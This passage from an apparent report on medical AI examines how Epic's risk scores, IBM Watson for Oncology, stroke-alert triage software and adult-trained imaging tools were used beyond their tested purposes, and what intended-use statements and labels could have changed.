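| Untested uses | Patients with COVID-19; choosing patients for beds with less monitoring | Warning of sepsis before clinicians have ordered tests or antibiotics |
| Threshold | Set and test locally; expect to miss many patients at a high threshold | Set and test locally; report the alerts needed to find one case |
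| Reasons to stop and retest | A new disease, or a change in who is in the hospital | A sudden rise in alerts, or a change in how doctors order tests |

The entry about COVID-19 probably would not have changed much in the spring of 2020. Michigan and Parkview knew that the index had no published evidence for these patients and used it because they had nothing better, although a nurse who saw only the score may not have known this. The entry about beds with less monitoring might have done more, since several hospitals were looking for patients they could safely move, and Epic did not mention in either of its announcements that identifying these patients was a separate task that needed its own test.

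The line about clinicians' orders would have been the most useful one for the Sepsis Model. A hospital that bought the tool to catch overlooked cases could not tell from the reported AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had measured something other than how well it caught them. An administrator with access to the formula could have worked this out from the antibiotics among its inputs, but a doctor answering an alert at night could not.

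Complaints from the wards led the Michigan hospital to pause its sepsis alerts. Its own test of the Deterioration Index gave it a reason not to choose field-hospital patients by score alone, but the surge that would have required that choice never came. Outside scrutiny also led to some changes in Epic's model briefs. After Lu's team circulated a draft of its review and spoke with Epic's data scientists, the company added margins of error and more detail on how its models handle missing data.

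## IBM Watson for Oncology, from one New York cancer center to hospitals abroad

Watson for Oncology was an IBM program that returned a ranked list of cancer treatments after a nurse or doctor entered a patient's details. IBM developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, whose doctors trained it. The program spread largely on the cancer center's reputation, and from the mid-2010s IBM sold it to hospitals in India, South Korea, China, Thailand and elsewhere.

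### How the program learned to rank treatments

In 2017, reporters at the health news site STAT found that Watson's treatment rankings came entirely from the New York center's doctors, although IBM's marketing suggested that Watson could find new insights in masses of medical data. Scientific American republished the investigation as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

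IBM and the center built the program one cancer at a time. The breast cancer module could draw on 270 facts about a patient, such as the type of tumor, earlier treatments and other illnesses, according to *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021). The center's doctors went through a series of patient cases and marked every treatment green (recommended), orange (for consideration) or red (not recommended) for each one. The program learned to give similar answers for similar patients. It did not learn from patients' outcomes, such as how long they lived.

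STAT's reporters watched three of the center's oncologists and five IBM engineers do this for bladder cancer. The group had to decide what to recommend when the cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation oncologist pointed out that randomized trials did not cover many of these decisions, but the group still had to choose colors. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the result "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that long experience is the next best thing to trials.

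The program also searched the medical literature and displayed articles beside its recommendations, but the articles did not determine the ranking. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast surgeon, sometimes saw it recommend a taxane (a type of chemotherapy drug) for a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, with a supporting study of patients whose cancer had reached them.

Many of the training cases were invented. The center said it had started with real patients' data, but IBM then decided that *synthetic* cases representing groups of the center's patients would work better. It gave two reasons: old records can reflect outdated care, and invented cases can include more treatment options than the center's doctors had actually used. Both are reasonable, but an invented patient has no outcome that could show the doctor chose badly. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe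 and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) reports that, according to internal IBM documents, one or two doctors trained the program for each type of cancer. IBM continued to say that it had used real patients' data.

IBM told STAT that specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had validated the program before its release, so it was validated at the same hospital that had trained it.

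### Sale to hospitals abroad

By September 2017 more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, but only two U.S. hospitals had adopted it. In July 2018 IBM told Fortune (2018) that 230 hospitals were using its cancer products, a figure that included users of its genetics software. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

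Neither American nor South Korean regulators required IBM to run a clinical trial first. Andrew Norden, then IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, dismissed the idea of requiring one and compared it to demanding a randomized trial of parachutes. When STAT published its investigation, the only studies of the program were conference abstracts. All but one came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among the authors, or both.

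Some buyers misunderstood whose advice they were getting. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a lung surgeon told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group believed Watson's database held information on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had worked best.

Hospitals also differed in how much they relied on Watson. In Thailand, Bumrungrad International Hospital added its own guidelines, but its doctors saw little point in having the program repeat them. At UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no cancer specialists, doctors followed the program's suggestions nearly 100% of the time.

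### How often local doctors agreed

Most research on Watson for Oncology measured *concordance*, the share of patients for whom the program and local doctors agreed on treatment. The doctors were usually a *tumor board*, a panel of specialists who decide on treatment together. Researchers typically counted a match if the board's choice was green or orange on Watson's list.

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 26 such studies from five countries. The table shows some of the larger ones, plus the American study.

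| Country | Cancer | Patients | Green or orange | Green only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Breast | 638 | 93% | 62% |
| United States | Breast | 88 | 88% | 79% |
| China | Breast | 1,301 | 69% | 25% |
| China | Lung | 310 | 85% | 35% |
| China | Colorectal | 250 | 91% | 81% |
| China | Colorectal | 175 | 67% | 44% |
| China | Stomach | 235 | 55% | 43% |
| South Korea | Colorectal | 656 | 66% | 49% |
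| South Korea | Stomach | 322 | 87% | 73% |

Agreement depends heavily on what counts as a match. Among the 310 Chinese patients with lung cancer, it was 85% if orange options counted and 35% if they did not. Agreement in the two Chinese colorectal studies differed by 24 percentage points, so country and cancer type do not fully explain the variation between studies.

Some of the most extreme agreement rates come from small groups. A Chinese study of 362 patients found agreement for five of 42 stomach cancer patients (12%) and 23 of 24 ovarian cancer patients (96%). Korea Biomedical Review reported 50% agreement for stomach cancer at Konyang University Hospital in South Korea, which had only 12 such cases. An unpublished test at a Danish hospital found about 33% agreement, and the hospital decided not to buy the program.

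*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from India, China and South Korea. Local doctors' treatment choices matched Watson's green (recommended) or orange (for consideration) options in 82% of cases, and its green options in 53%. In the seven studies with full details, doctors had chosen a treatment that Watson marked red (not recommended) for 166 of 1,738 patients, almost one in ten.

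### Why agreement varied

Differences between national guidelines account for part of the variation. To isolate these differences, Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018), in *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, tested Watson on 190 invented patients who had undergone surgery for colon cancer. The patients covered every branch of the Dutch guideline on whether to give chemotherapy after surgery. For 69 patients (36%), Watson recommended chemotherapy that the Dutch guideline did not support. For another 96 (51%), it listed such chemotherapy for consideration. The team found no such conflicts when it checked the same cases against the guideline of the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network.

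The team picked cases to cover the guideline, not to match who comes to a clinic, so the 36% is not an error rate for real patients. The researchers did not judge which guideline was better. But the program, patients and method were the same in both comparisons, so the conflicts came from the difference between the Dutch and American guidelines.

Many disagreements were about drugs that local doctors could not prescribe or that Watson did not list. Among 102 Chinese patients with breast cancer that had spread, agreement was 27.5%. About 40% of the disagreements arose because Watson recommended CDK4/6 inhibitors, a class of drug that China had not yet approved. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of 149 Chinese patients with lung cancer, in which researchers estimated that agreement would rise from 66% to 93% if Watson offered two drugs in common use in China.

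Insurance had a similar effect. In one South Korean study, national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. Another South Korean team found that agreement between Watson and doctors in advanced colorectal cancer was 64% before insurance began to pay for *biologics* (drugs made from living cells, such as antibodies) and 20% afterwards. Doctors switched to the new drugs, while Watson continued to recommend older chemotherapy.

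Stomach cancer had the lowest pooled agreement, 58% compared with 89% for breast cancer. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to large differences between China and the United States in surgery and the treatment that follows it. Agreement also varied by stage, and in colorectal cancer it was 91% for stages I to III and 75% for stage IV, when the cancer has spread to distant organs. In lung cancer it was higher for stage IV, at 91%, than for the earlier stages, at 63%.

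Patients' ability to tolerate treatment was another source of disagreement. The vice superintendent of the Taipei Cancer Center said that Taiwanese patients often receive lower doses than Americans to limit side effects. In the Thai study, specialists rejected the chemotherapy Watson recommended for a 75-year-old with lung cancer because they considered it too toxic at that age.

### Why agreement is not evidence of benefit

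If Watson and the tumor board choose the same treatment, the patient gets what they would have got without Watson. Watson can improve treatment only in cases where the two disagree, and only if it is right in enough of them. The agreement rate doesn't show how often it is right in those cases. The Danish doctors disagreed with the program about two-thirds of the time, which could mean that Watson's advice was poor or that it was often better than their own judgment. Norden similarly told Fierce Biotech that the Indian study was not designed to show whether the doctors or the program were right. He also said that the study's 90% agreement rate, an early result, validated the system as useful.

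Suwanvecho and colleagues came closer to testing whether Watson's or the doctors' choices were right. At Bumrungrad, they paired Watson's recommendation with the treatment doctors had given, and asked a panel of the hospital's oncologists to judge each pair without knowing which treatment was Watson's. In 219 of 313 pairs (70%), the two treatments were identical or the panel found both acceptable. The panel accepted only the doctors' treatment in 47 pairs, only Watson's in 19, and neither in 28.

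When only one of the two treatments was acceptable, it was the doctors' choice about 70% of the time. In the other 19 pairs, only Watson's choice was acceptable, which suggests that a second opinion from Watson could sometimes have helped. But the panel defined "acceptable" as consistent with the hospital's own practice, and that definition favored the hospital's doctors. IBM funded the study, which included only cases where Watson's recommended treatment was available in Thailand. This excluded one of the main causes of disagreement between Watson and doctors elsewhere.

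Some studies linked agreement with Watson to longer survival. Among 235 Chinese patients with stomach cancer, those whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived for 30 months on average, compared with 16 months for the others. This does not show that following Watson helped, because doctors often depart from standard treatment when a patient is too frail or too poor for it, and such patients tend to die sooner anyway. The researchers adjusted for other factors, but could do so only for those in the records.

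In the American study in the table, breast cancer experts agreed with Watson 81% of the time both before and after seeing its advice, while agreement among doctors with little experience of breast cancer rose from 63% to 88%. Less experienced doctors are the most likely to benefit from good advice, but they are also the least able to notice when a recommendation does not suit their patient or country. The near-total agreement at the Mongolian hospital is therefore the least informative figure, because no specialist was there to disagree.

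### The internal documents

In July 2018 STAT reported on slides that Norden had presented inside IBM in June and July 2017. KFF Health News quotes STAT's finding that IBM's specialists and customers had identified "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" while IBM was promoting the product. According to the slides, the problem came from training the system on a small number of invented cases and the views of a few specialists for each cancer.

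In the best-known example, Gizmodo reported, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug's label warns of severe or fatal bleeding. The slides also quoted a doctor at Jupiter, who said the hospital had bought the product "for marketing" and could not use it for most cases. According to Advisory Board, the slides stated that IBM had designed studies to produce favorable results.

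IBM told Fortune that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation". IBM said it had released 11 updates in the past year and added national guidelines for several cancers. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the unsafe recommendations came from testing and had not gone to real patients. It added that the tool was meant to supplement a doctor's judgment, not replace it.

No report has identified a patient harmed by Watson's advice. The slides do not show how common the unsafe recommendations were, and the Dutch team found no serious conflict with American guidelines when they ran 190 colon cancer cases through a 2017 version. But the center's defense depended on a doctor who could recognize a bad recommendation, and IBM's customers included a hospital with no oncologist.

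In 2022 IBM sold its Watson Health business, which became a separate company called Merative under the investment firm Francisco Partners.

### Reputation in place of a local test

IBM's press releases promoted Memorial Sloan Kettering as Watson's only trainer, and an oncologist on IBM's blog presented that training as a strength of the product. The center's reputation was evidence that its doctors knew how to treat cancer in New York, with American drugs and mostly affluent patients, but not that their choices would suit a patient in Busan whose insurance did not cover the recommended drug. Many buyers knew who had trained the program but did not ask whether it worked for their own patients. Manipal Hospitals in India adopted Watson before comparing it with their tumor board, according to ecancer. By contrast, a research partnership in eye screening tested its software in the new setting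 first.

A local check would not have taken much work. The Dutch researchers needed about a minute and a half to enter each case once they had practiced, so entering all 190 took roughly a working day. Writing the cases took longer, but other hospitals in the same country could have reused them. Keikes and colleagues suggested keeping such a set and running it regularly, because users could not tell whether a new version had changed the advice.

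IBM could also have told buyers much of this in writing. An intended-use statement might have read:

> Doctors at one New York cancer center chose the treatments this program recommends, following American guidelines and, where evidence was limited, their own experience. The program recommends drugs sold in the United States without checking whether your patients can get and afford them. Nobody has tested whether its advice improves survival. A cancer specialist should check every recommendation against your national guidelines.

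In 2021, Suwanvecho and colleagues, several of whom worked for IBM, wrote that Watson's suggestions reflected the treatments available in the United States. By then IBM had been selling the program abroad for more than five years.

The statement's first sentence would have corrected the belief at Jupiter that Watson offered a worldwide consultation. The sentence on drugs would have given a hospital in China or South Korea a reason to compare the program's recommendations with its own list of approved and insured drugs before paying for it. The statement would have added little for the Danish and Dutch specialists, who worked out these limits without one. Its last sentence would have ruled out the way UB Songdo used the program, although the hospital might reasonably have preferred the New York center's advice to a generalist's guess.

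For drugs, a technical limit would probably have worked better than a warning. The program could have left out treatments that a country had not approved, so doctors would not have had to remember the warning for each patient. IBM said that hospitals could customize Watson for local drugs and costs, but this left the adjustment up to the buyer instead of making it a condition of the sale.

### Newer AI systems

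Researchers now ask similar questions about chatbots, mostly with the same measure. Wu and colleagues found 15 studies that compared the recommendations of *large language models*, the technology behind ChatGPT, with those of tumor boards. Agreement ranged from 16% to 93%. Ten of the studies came from Germany, and the largest had 171 patients. Each took place in a single country, so none shows whether the same model's advice is as good in another. The models tested, such as ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are far weaker than those available at the end of 2026.

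A doctor can give a language model the local guideline along with the patient's details, which was not possible with Watson. In a Spanish study of 52 patients with lung cancer, including guidelines in the request improved the model's agreement with the tumor board. Supplying the guideline addresses the problem the Dutch team found, but only if the doctor knows to do it, and the Spanish study did not measure whether patients did better.

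## Stroke-alert software read as a diagnosis

Watson's advice was safe only if a specialist checked it. Stroke-alert software relies on a similar check by a radiologist, and the first maker and the FDA wrote that check into the software's intended use from the beginning. Clinicians misuse the software by giving it the wrong role, treating an alert, or the absence of one, as a diagnosis.

Most strokes happen when a clot cuts off blood to part of the brain. A blockage in one of the brain's main arteries is called a *large vessel occlusion* (LVO). A specialist can often remove the clot through a thin tube threaded up an artery (*thrombectomy*), but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. To find the blockage, the hospital takes a *CT angiogram*, a CT scan with injected dye that makes the arteries visible. Normally a radiologist reads the scan and then phones the stroke specialist.

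### A second route to the specialist

In February 2018 the FDA authorized the first stroke-alert tool, ContaCT, which its maker Viz.ai later renamed Viz LVO. According to the FDA's decision, which Innolitics reproduces on its site, the hospital's system sends a copy of each scan to Viz.ai's server, where the software traces the large arteries and measures how far the dye extends along them. If the dye-filled length is below a fixed threshold of 60 mm, the software sends a notification to a specialist's phone with a compressed preview of the images, and otherwise it sends nothing.

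The original scan stays in the radiologist's queue, as the federal definition of this type of device requires. Under the regulation, which FindLaw publishes, the software may not remove cases from the queue or mark a spot on the original image, and ordinary care "remains the default option for all cases".

The software saves time when an alert is right. In Viz.ai's test, 44 patients had a correctly flagged blockage and a recorded time for the radiologist's call. On average, the alert came 7 minutes after the scan and the call came after 59 minutes. The gain in treatment time is smaller. In a trial at four Houston stroke centers, described in AuntMinnie's *AI reduces treatment times in stroke patients*, the alerts brought thrombectomy forward by 11 minutes. *CATalyze-AI* (2026) found no faster transfer decisions in a network where smaller hospitals transfer patients to a larger one, but the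 hospitals had also begun to do more CT angiograms, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Hospitals adopted the alerts quickly. According to Fierce Biotech, more than 1,000 were using Viz.ai's platform by April 2022, though by then it also covered other conditions, such as brain bleeds.

### Why triage needs less evidence than diagnosis

Viz.ai tested ContaCT on 300 stored scans from two American sites, about half of which showed a large vessel occlusion. The software had a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%. Viz.ai did not test whether the software helped doctors read scans better, arguing that it had no diagnostic output beyond the notification, and the FDA accepted this. For software that helps doctors find or diagnose disease, the FDA asks under its rules for evidence that readers perform better with it, as the American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA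 CAD Petition* (2026) notes.

The FDA based its decision on what would happen after each possible result. A correct alert brings the specialist in sooner, and a false one takes up a little of the specialist's time. If the software misses a blockage, it sends no alert, and the radiologist finds the blockage as they would have without the software. The agency therefore concluded that a miss carried "no risk compared to standard of care".

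That conclusion holds only while the radiologist's reading decides what happens to the patient. If stroke teams stand down whenever no alert comes, a sensitivity of 87.8% means that about one in eight patients with an LVO may wait longer for treatment or never get it. The 300 scans don't support this use, because they don't show how the software compares with the radiologist it has replaced.

The FDA's 2018 decision lists, among the minor risks, that people might use the alerts for primary interpretation or as an aid to diagnosis. The measures against that risk were performance testing and labeling. Testing measures the software's accuracy but can't stop a doctor from misreading an alert, so the label had to prevent the misuse. The label stated that the software was not for diagnostic use beyond notification and that doctors should not rely on it "to make or confirm diagnosis".

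### The FDA's letter of April 2022

Four years later, the FDA wrote to health care providers because real-world use suggested that they might not know what the software was for. *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) warned that using the software outside its intended role could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. The letter did not name a product, give a number of incidents or describe a patient who was harmed, so it shows that the FDA was worried but not how common the misuse was.

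The agency made five recommendations to providers:

- Be aware that the software only flags suspicious scans, and never use it to replace an imaging physician's interpretation.
- Recognize that it cannot rule out an LVO. A patient whose scan it did not flag may still have one.
- Recognize that it can speed up work when the hospital uses it to set priorities.
- Recognize that it leaves every scan in the queue, so that an imaging physician still interprets the unflagged ones.
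- Find out which arteries the maker designed and tested it for, since it may not cover all of them. Check the latest label or ask the maker.

The first four recommendations restate the intended use. Only the fifth asks doctors to look something up, and in April 2022 the label was not much help because the indications for use of ContaCT and the competing Rapid LVO referred to a "large vessel occlusion" without saying which vessels counted.

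On July 26, 2023, the FDA added a newly published study to the letter and left its recommendations unchanged. American College of Radiology (2023) reports that the FDA funded the study and agency researchers worked on it with members of the college and two medical centers.

### Which blockages the software finds

*Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence* (Kunst et al., 2023) reviewed past consecutive emergency stroke scans at two hospitals that used different FDA-cleared tools. It compared each tool's results with the original radiology reports and sorted the blockages by artery. The internal carotid artery (ICA) carries blood up the neck into the brain. Its largest branch is the middle cerebral artery, whose first stretch is M1 and whose next branches are M2. The "all proximal vessels" row adds the near parts of the brain's other main arteries, including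 those at the back of the head.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 704 | 642 |
| Scans with no result from the software | 79 (11%) | 20 (3%) |
| Maker's sensitivity / specificity | 97% / 95.6% | 87.8% / 89.6% |
| Measured sensitivity / specificity, ICA and M1 | 85.3% / 91.9% | 90.7% / 97.9% |
| Sensitivity with M2 included | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Sensitivity for all proximal vessels | 59.9% | 59.4% |

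In the ICA and M1, the software at hospital B did slightly better than its maker had reported, while the software at hospital A fell 12 points short. Across all the proximal vessels, both missed about 40% of blockages. The table implies that at least 30% of the blockages at hospital A and 35% at hospital B lay outside the ICA and M1, a minimum that assumes the software missed all of them. Missing those blockages is not an error under a label that covers only the ICA and M1, but it matters a great deal to a doctor who takes the lack of an alert to mean that the patient has no blocked artery. The radiology reports may also have missed some blockages, which the study would then have counted as absent.

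Specialists already knew that sensitivity dropped beyond M1. *AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke on CT angiography*, a study of 1,822 scans in a New York hospital network, appeared online three months before the FDA's letter. In that study, Viz LVO's sensitivity was 93.8% for occlusions in the ICA and M1, and 74.6% when M2 occlusions were included.

Later evaluations report similar results. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* (2026) pools 11 studies with 10,937 patients and finds a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%, though results varied widely between studies. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of four commercial products, attributes much of the variation to the clot's location. It also describes a 50-patient comparison of two tools, each of which missed about a quarter of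 the LVOs.

In the largest recent comparison, Good Samaritan Hospital in San Jose, California, ran RapidAI's and Viz.ai's software side by side on 1,589 consecutive stroke alerts over two years. Healio's *RapidAI may be more accurate than VizAI in detecting large vessel occlusion* (2025) covered the early results, and RapidAI's *DUEL Study published in AJNR* summarizes the May 2026 paper. After the researchers excluded unsuitable scans, 1,523 remained, 147 of them with a blockage in the ICA or M1. RapidAI's software found 144 of these blockages (98%) and Viz.ai's found 108 (73.5%).

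The winner's blog is not a neutral source, and the study covers one hospital. The researchers also counted severely narrowed arteries as LVOs, which may explain part of the gap, because RapidAI's FDA summary defines an LVO this way and Viz.ai's indications for use don't mention narrowing. The result still matters to any hospital that uses Viz LVO, because 73.5% is well below the 87.8% in the FDA's 2018 decision and the 93.8% in New York.

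### How clinicians come to rely on an alert

Suppose a patient with a weak arm reaches a small hospital at night. The hospital takes a CT angiogram, and a copy goes to the software. At the average times in Viz.ai's test, the stroke specialist would get an alert after 7 minutes and hear from a radiologist after 59. For most of that hour, the specialist would have only the software's result on the scan. Researchers whom the FDA cited in 2018 estimated that each minute saved before treatment gives a patient 4.2 more days of healthy life on average. At that rate, a patient would lose about seven months of healthy life during a 50-minute wait for the radiologist, so it is understandably tempting to act on the alert alone.

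The specialist who receives a stroke alert by phone has probably never read the software's label. Viz.ai's 2018 documents put the limitations in the label and a user manual, while the notification carried a recommendation to review the images. In its 2023 comment on the two-hospital study, the American College of Radiology warned that sending alerts directly to decision-makers through the maker's phone app can bypass the radiologist who would have checked the result. Clinicians may then mistake triage output for a diagnosis, it said, because there is "minimal to no warning" that the output is only for triage. The college considered this most likely where no expert radiologist is available in real time. It represents radiologists and so has an interest in keeping them involved, but its account fits the way the software delivers results.

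Vivek Bansal, who leads neuroradiology for the practice group Radiology Partners, was more sympathetic in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, saying that any over-reliance may come from teams trying to do the right thing for the patient under tight time constraints. Neurologists and surgeons know the brain's arteries well, but they may not examine CT images as closely as the pictures they take while operating. The small branches weave in and out of successive slices, so a doctor has to scroll up and down to follow each one, which is hard on a phone in a bright room. Bansal still found the software very helpful for triage, because it helped him decide which scan to open next when he had 40 urgent ones on his list.

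The lack of an alert is harder to interpret than an alert, because unflagged scans usually don't show the kind of blockage the software looks for. In the San Jose study, Viz.ai's software sent no alert for about 1,290 scans, of which 39 showed a blockage in the ICA or M1. A doctor who took every unflagged scan as clear of such a blockage would have been right 97% of the time, mainly because only one patient in ten had one, but would have missed more than a quarter of the patients who did. Months of experience with the software would mostly teach the doctor to trust the lack of an alert.

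The absence of an alert can also mean that the software never analyzed the scan. ContaCT rejects scans with missing slices, metal in the brain or badly timed dye, and Viz.ai left such scans out of its 2018 test. At hospital A in Kunst and colleagues' study, 79 scans had no result.

Some teams do not treat a negative result as final. In *CATalyze-AI*, the software gave 54 patients a low probability of LVO on their CT angiograms, but 14 of them went on to have a thrombectomy. They would not have had it if their doctors had relied on the low rating.

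### What the letter could change

The FDA's letter could inform doctors but not oblige them to follow it, because off-label use remains their choice, as BioWorld pointed out. The letter also may not have reached the neurologists and emergency doctors who receive the alerts on their phones and are more likely than radiologists to mistake them for a diagnosis. BioWorld and Diagnostic Imaging both presented the letter as a reminder to radiologists, who read every scan anyway.

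The FDA also wrote that it was working with the makers, two of which then changed their software's indications. RapidAI's parent company prepared an application 18 days after the letter, and the FDA cleared it on May 31, 2022. The new indications for Rapid LVO name the ICA and M1, and the FDA summary, which Innolitics reproduces, cautions that the tool is "not for diagnostic decision making". Viz.ai followed in October. Its new indications name the same two arteries, and the company added information on the software's limits to the phone app. Neither document mentions the letter, but the changes closely match its fifth recommendation.

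The new text in Viz.ai's app probably did more than the letter, since it reaches the person holding the phone. But it described limits the product had had since 2018. According to the summary on Innolitics, the algorithm was unchanged, and Viz.ai tested only that the new information appeared correctly on the screen. It did not have to show that doctors read the text, understood it or acted differently. The studies published since then measure which blockages the software finds, not whether stroke teams wait for the radiologist. The same is true of the one study the FDA added to its letter in 2023, so it can't show whether the letter reduced misuse.

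A warning inside the alert has an obvious weakness. The dangerous case is the one in which no alert arrives, and a warning attached to an alert never appears there. Under the 2018 design, a doctor also could not tell a scan that the software had found clear from one that it had failed to analyze. The app could instead show a status line for every scan, for example:

| What happened | Alert under the 2018 design | Status line the app could show |
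|---|---|---|
| The software suspects a blockage | Notification with preview images | Possible blockage in the ICA or M1. Not a diagnosis. No radiologist has read this scan yet. |
| The software suspects nothing | None | The software checked only the ICA and M1 and can miss blockages there. No radiologist has read this scan yet. |
| The software could not use the scan | None | The software did not analyze this scan. No radiologist has read it yet. |

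The sentence about the radiologist is the most useful part, because it tells the doctor that the radiologist's report is still to come. The app would need a link to the hospital's radiology reports to remove that sentence once the report arrives. The lines should also appear in the patient's entry, not as notifications. In San Jose, Viz.ai's software flagged about 15% of scans, so sending a message for every scan would mean more than six times as many notifications. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* (2026) warns that false alarms already make clinicians less responsive to alerts. The rest of the product would have to agree with the status line. Some European radiology software carries disclaimers that contradict the product's own claims, which gives the doctor no clear instruction. A hospital could test the idea by comparing how often its teams stand down before the radiologist's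 report, with and without the status line.

American rules do not require anything like this. The regulation on triage software requires makers to describe the intended users, their training and the situations in which the software may fail, but it lets them put all of this in the manual. Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt some products from review, on the condition that users could open the instructions within the software and that makers sold only to sites that train their users. The FDA refused. The American College of Radiology supported the training requirement for such software whether or not the petition was granted, and wrote that vague descriptions of users in intended-use statements can lead to misinformed medical use. Rapid LVO's summary is an example. Its indications refer to "trained radiologists", but one of its tables gives the primary user as "clinician".

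The petition also argued that radiologists readily notice when such software goes wrong. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA replied that a patient's true condition may not be known until after the output has led to a misdiagnosis.

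## Imaging AI built for adults and used on children

Developers built and tested most imaging AI on adults. In July 2022, the American College of Radiology (ACR) listed 193 FDA-cleared imaging tools in its catalog, but only six were cleared for children. Those six processed or measured images, and none of the tools for triage, detection or diagnosis had pediatric clearance, according to Sammer (2022), in *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients*. Marla Sammer is a pediatric radiologist who chairs the college's working group on AI for children.

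### Why children's scans differ

A young child's chest is more barrel-shaped than an adult's. On an infant's X-ray, the lungs look triangular, the diaphragm sits high and the heart fills more of the picture. Growing vertebrae are often slightly wedge-shaped, and software can mistake that shape for a fracture.

Children also get different diseases from adults. A vomiting baby may have pyloric stenosis, in which a thickened muscle blocks the way out of the stomach, but doctors do not see this as a cause of vomiting in adults. Findings that both groups share can also look different. In one comparison, lung nodules (small spots that may be cancer) averaged 5.4 mm across in children and 11.0 mm in adults.

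Young children also move during scans, which blurs the image, and cannot hold their breath on request, which leaves less air in their lungs. Radiologists worry more about radiation in children, who have more years ahead in which it could cause harm, so they use ultrasound more often.

*Lack of children in public medical imaging data* tested programs trained to recognize an enlarged heart on four collections of adult chest X-rays. When the programs were run on images of healthy people, they wrongly flagged children under 11 more often the younger the children were, whichever collection had supplied the training images. Adjusting the contrast of the children's images did not fix this, so the cause is probably the children's anatomy rather than image quality.

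Developers have few images of children to train AI on. According to *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* from Cincinnati Children's, the ratio of adult to child images in public datasets is 128 to 1 for X-rays and 317 to 1 for CT.

### How adult software reaches children

Most children are scanned outside children's hospitals. Sammer cites a study in which children's hospitals performed just over a quarter of pediatric CT scans. The rest took place in hospitals that mostly treat adults and buy software for adult patients.

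A hospital may connect a tool for detecting brain bleeds to its emergency CT scanner and send it every head scan, including children's, without any doctor deciding to use it on a child. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology* warns that this accidental off-label use could falsely alarm or falsely reassure the clinical team.

Doctors also use adult tools on children deliberately. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the label* points out that off-label use was already widespread in pediatrics before AI, because most drugs and devices lack specific FDA authorization for children. A pediatrician who regularly adapts adult products has little reason to treat software differently.

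### How much accuracy adult tools lose

Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed studies that tested adult tools on children without adapting them. They searched for studies published between January 2014 and June 2025, screened 5,642 abstracts and kept 20 studies, which covered 16 groups of young patients ranging from 30 to 7,357 people. Half of the studies tested commercial products. The researchers compared results study by study because the tasks and measures differed too much to pool the results.

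All but two of the studies reported worse performance in children. The table shows a selection.

| Task | Measure | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules on CT, older type of program | Sensitivity | 84% | 68% |
| Lung nodules on CT, deep-learning program | Sensitivity | 96% | 53% |
| Lung nodules on CT, Siemens product, ages 12–18 | Sensitivity | 68–100% | 26–39% |
| Spine fractures on X-ray | Sensitivity | Up to 94% | 18% |
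| Pneumonia on chest X-ray | AUC | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Outlining abdominal organs on CT | Dice score | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Thyroid cancer on ultrasound | AUC | 0.92–0.94 | 0.91–0.93 |

The *Dice score* measures how much the software's outline of an organ overlaps with an expert's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

Nodule detection fell most, from 68–100% sensitivity in adults to 26–68% in children. The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because one team ran both programs on adults and children and allowed each program two false alarms per scan. The deep-learning program performed better than the other in adults but worse in children, so a hospital that chose it for its adult results would have had the weaker tool for its younger patients.

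Nodule size explains part of the loss in sensitivity. A test of the Siemens product on 30 teenagers found a sensitivity of 39% on scans with 1 mm slices and 26% on scans with 3 mm slices. Sensitivity rose to 68% and 49% when the team left out nodules smaller than the maker said the software could detect. Missing these small nodules still matters, because they make up a larger share of nodules in children than in adults.

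Segmentation programs, which outline organs, lost the most accuracy in the youngest children. A program built to outline adults' lungs on X-rays had a Dice score of 0.95 in adults, 0.94 in patients aged 11 to 17, 0.83 in those aged 2 to 10, and 0.37 in those under 2. Another program, which outlines organs on CT, scored 0.80 to 0.92 in adults and 0.07 to 0.65 in children up to the age of 2. Doctors use such outlines to plan radiotherapy, so an uncorrected poor outline can put the dose in the wrong place.

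One of the larger studies tested Lunit Insight, a commercial program for chest X-rays, on 2,273 images from two hospitals in the same city. Its accuracy was 87.5%, compared with the 97–99% the vendor reported for adults. Children aged 2 or younger accounted for 81.5% of the wrong results. When the team excluded these children and ignored the program's heart-size results, accuracy rose to 96.9%.

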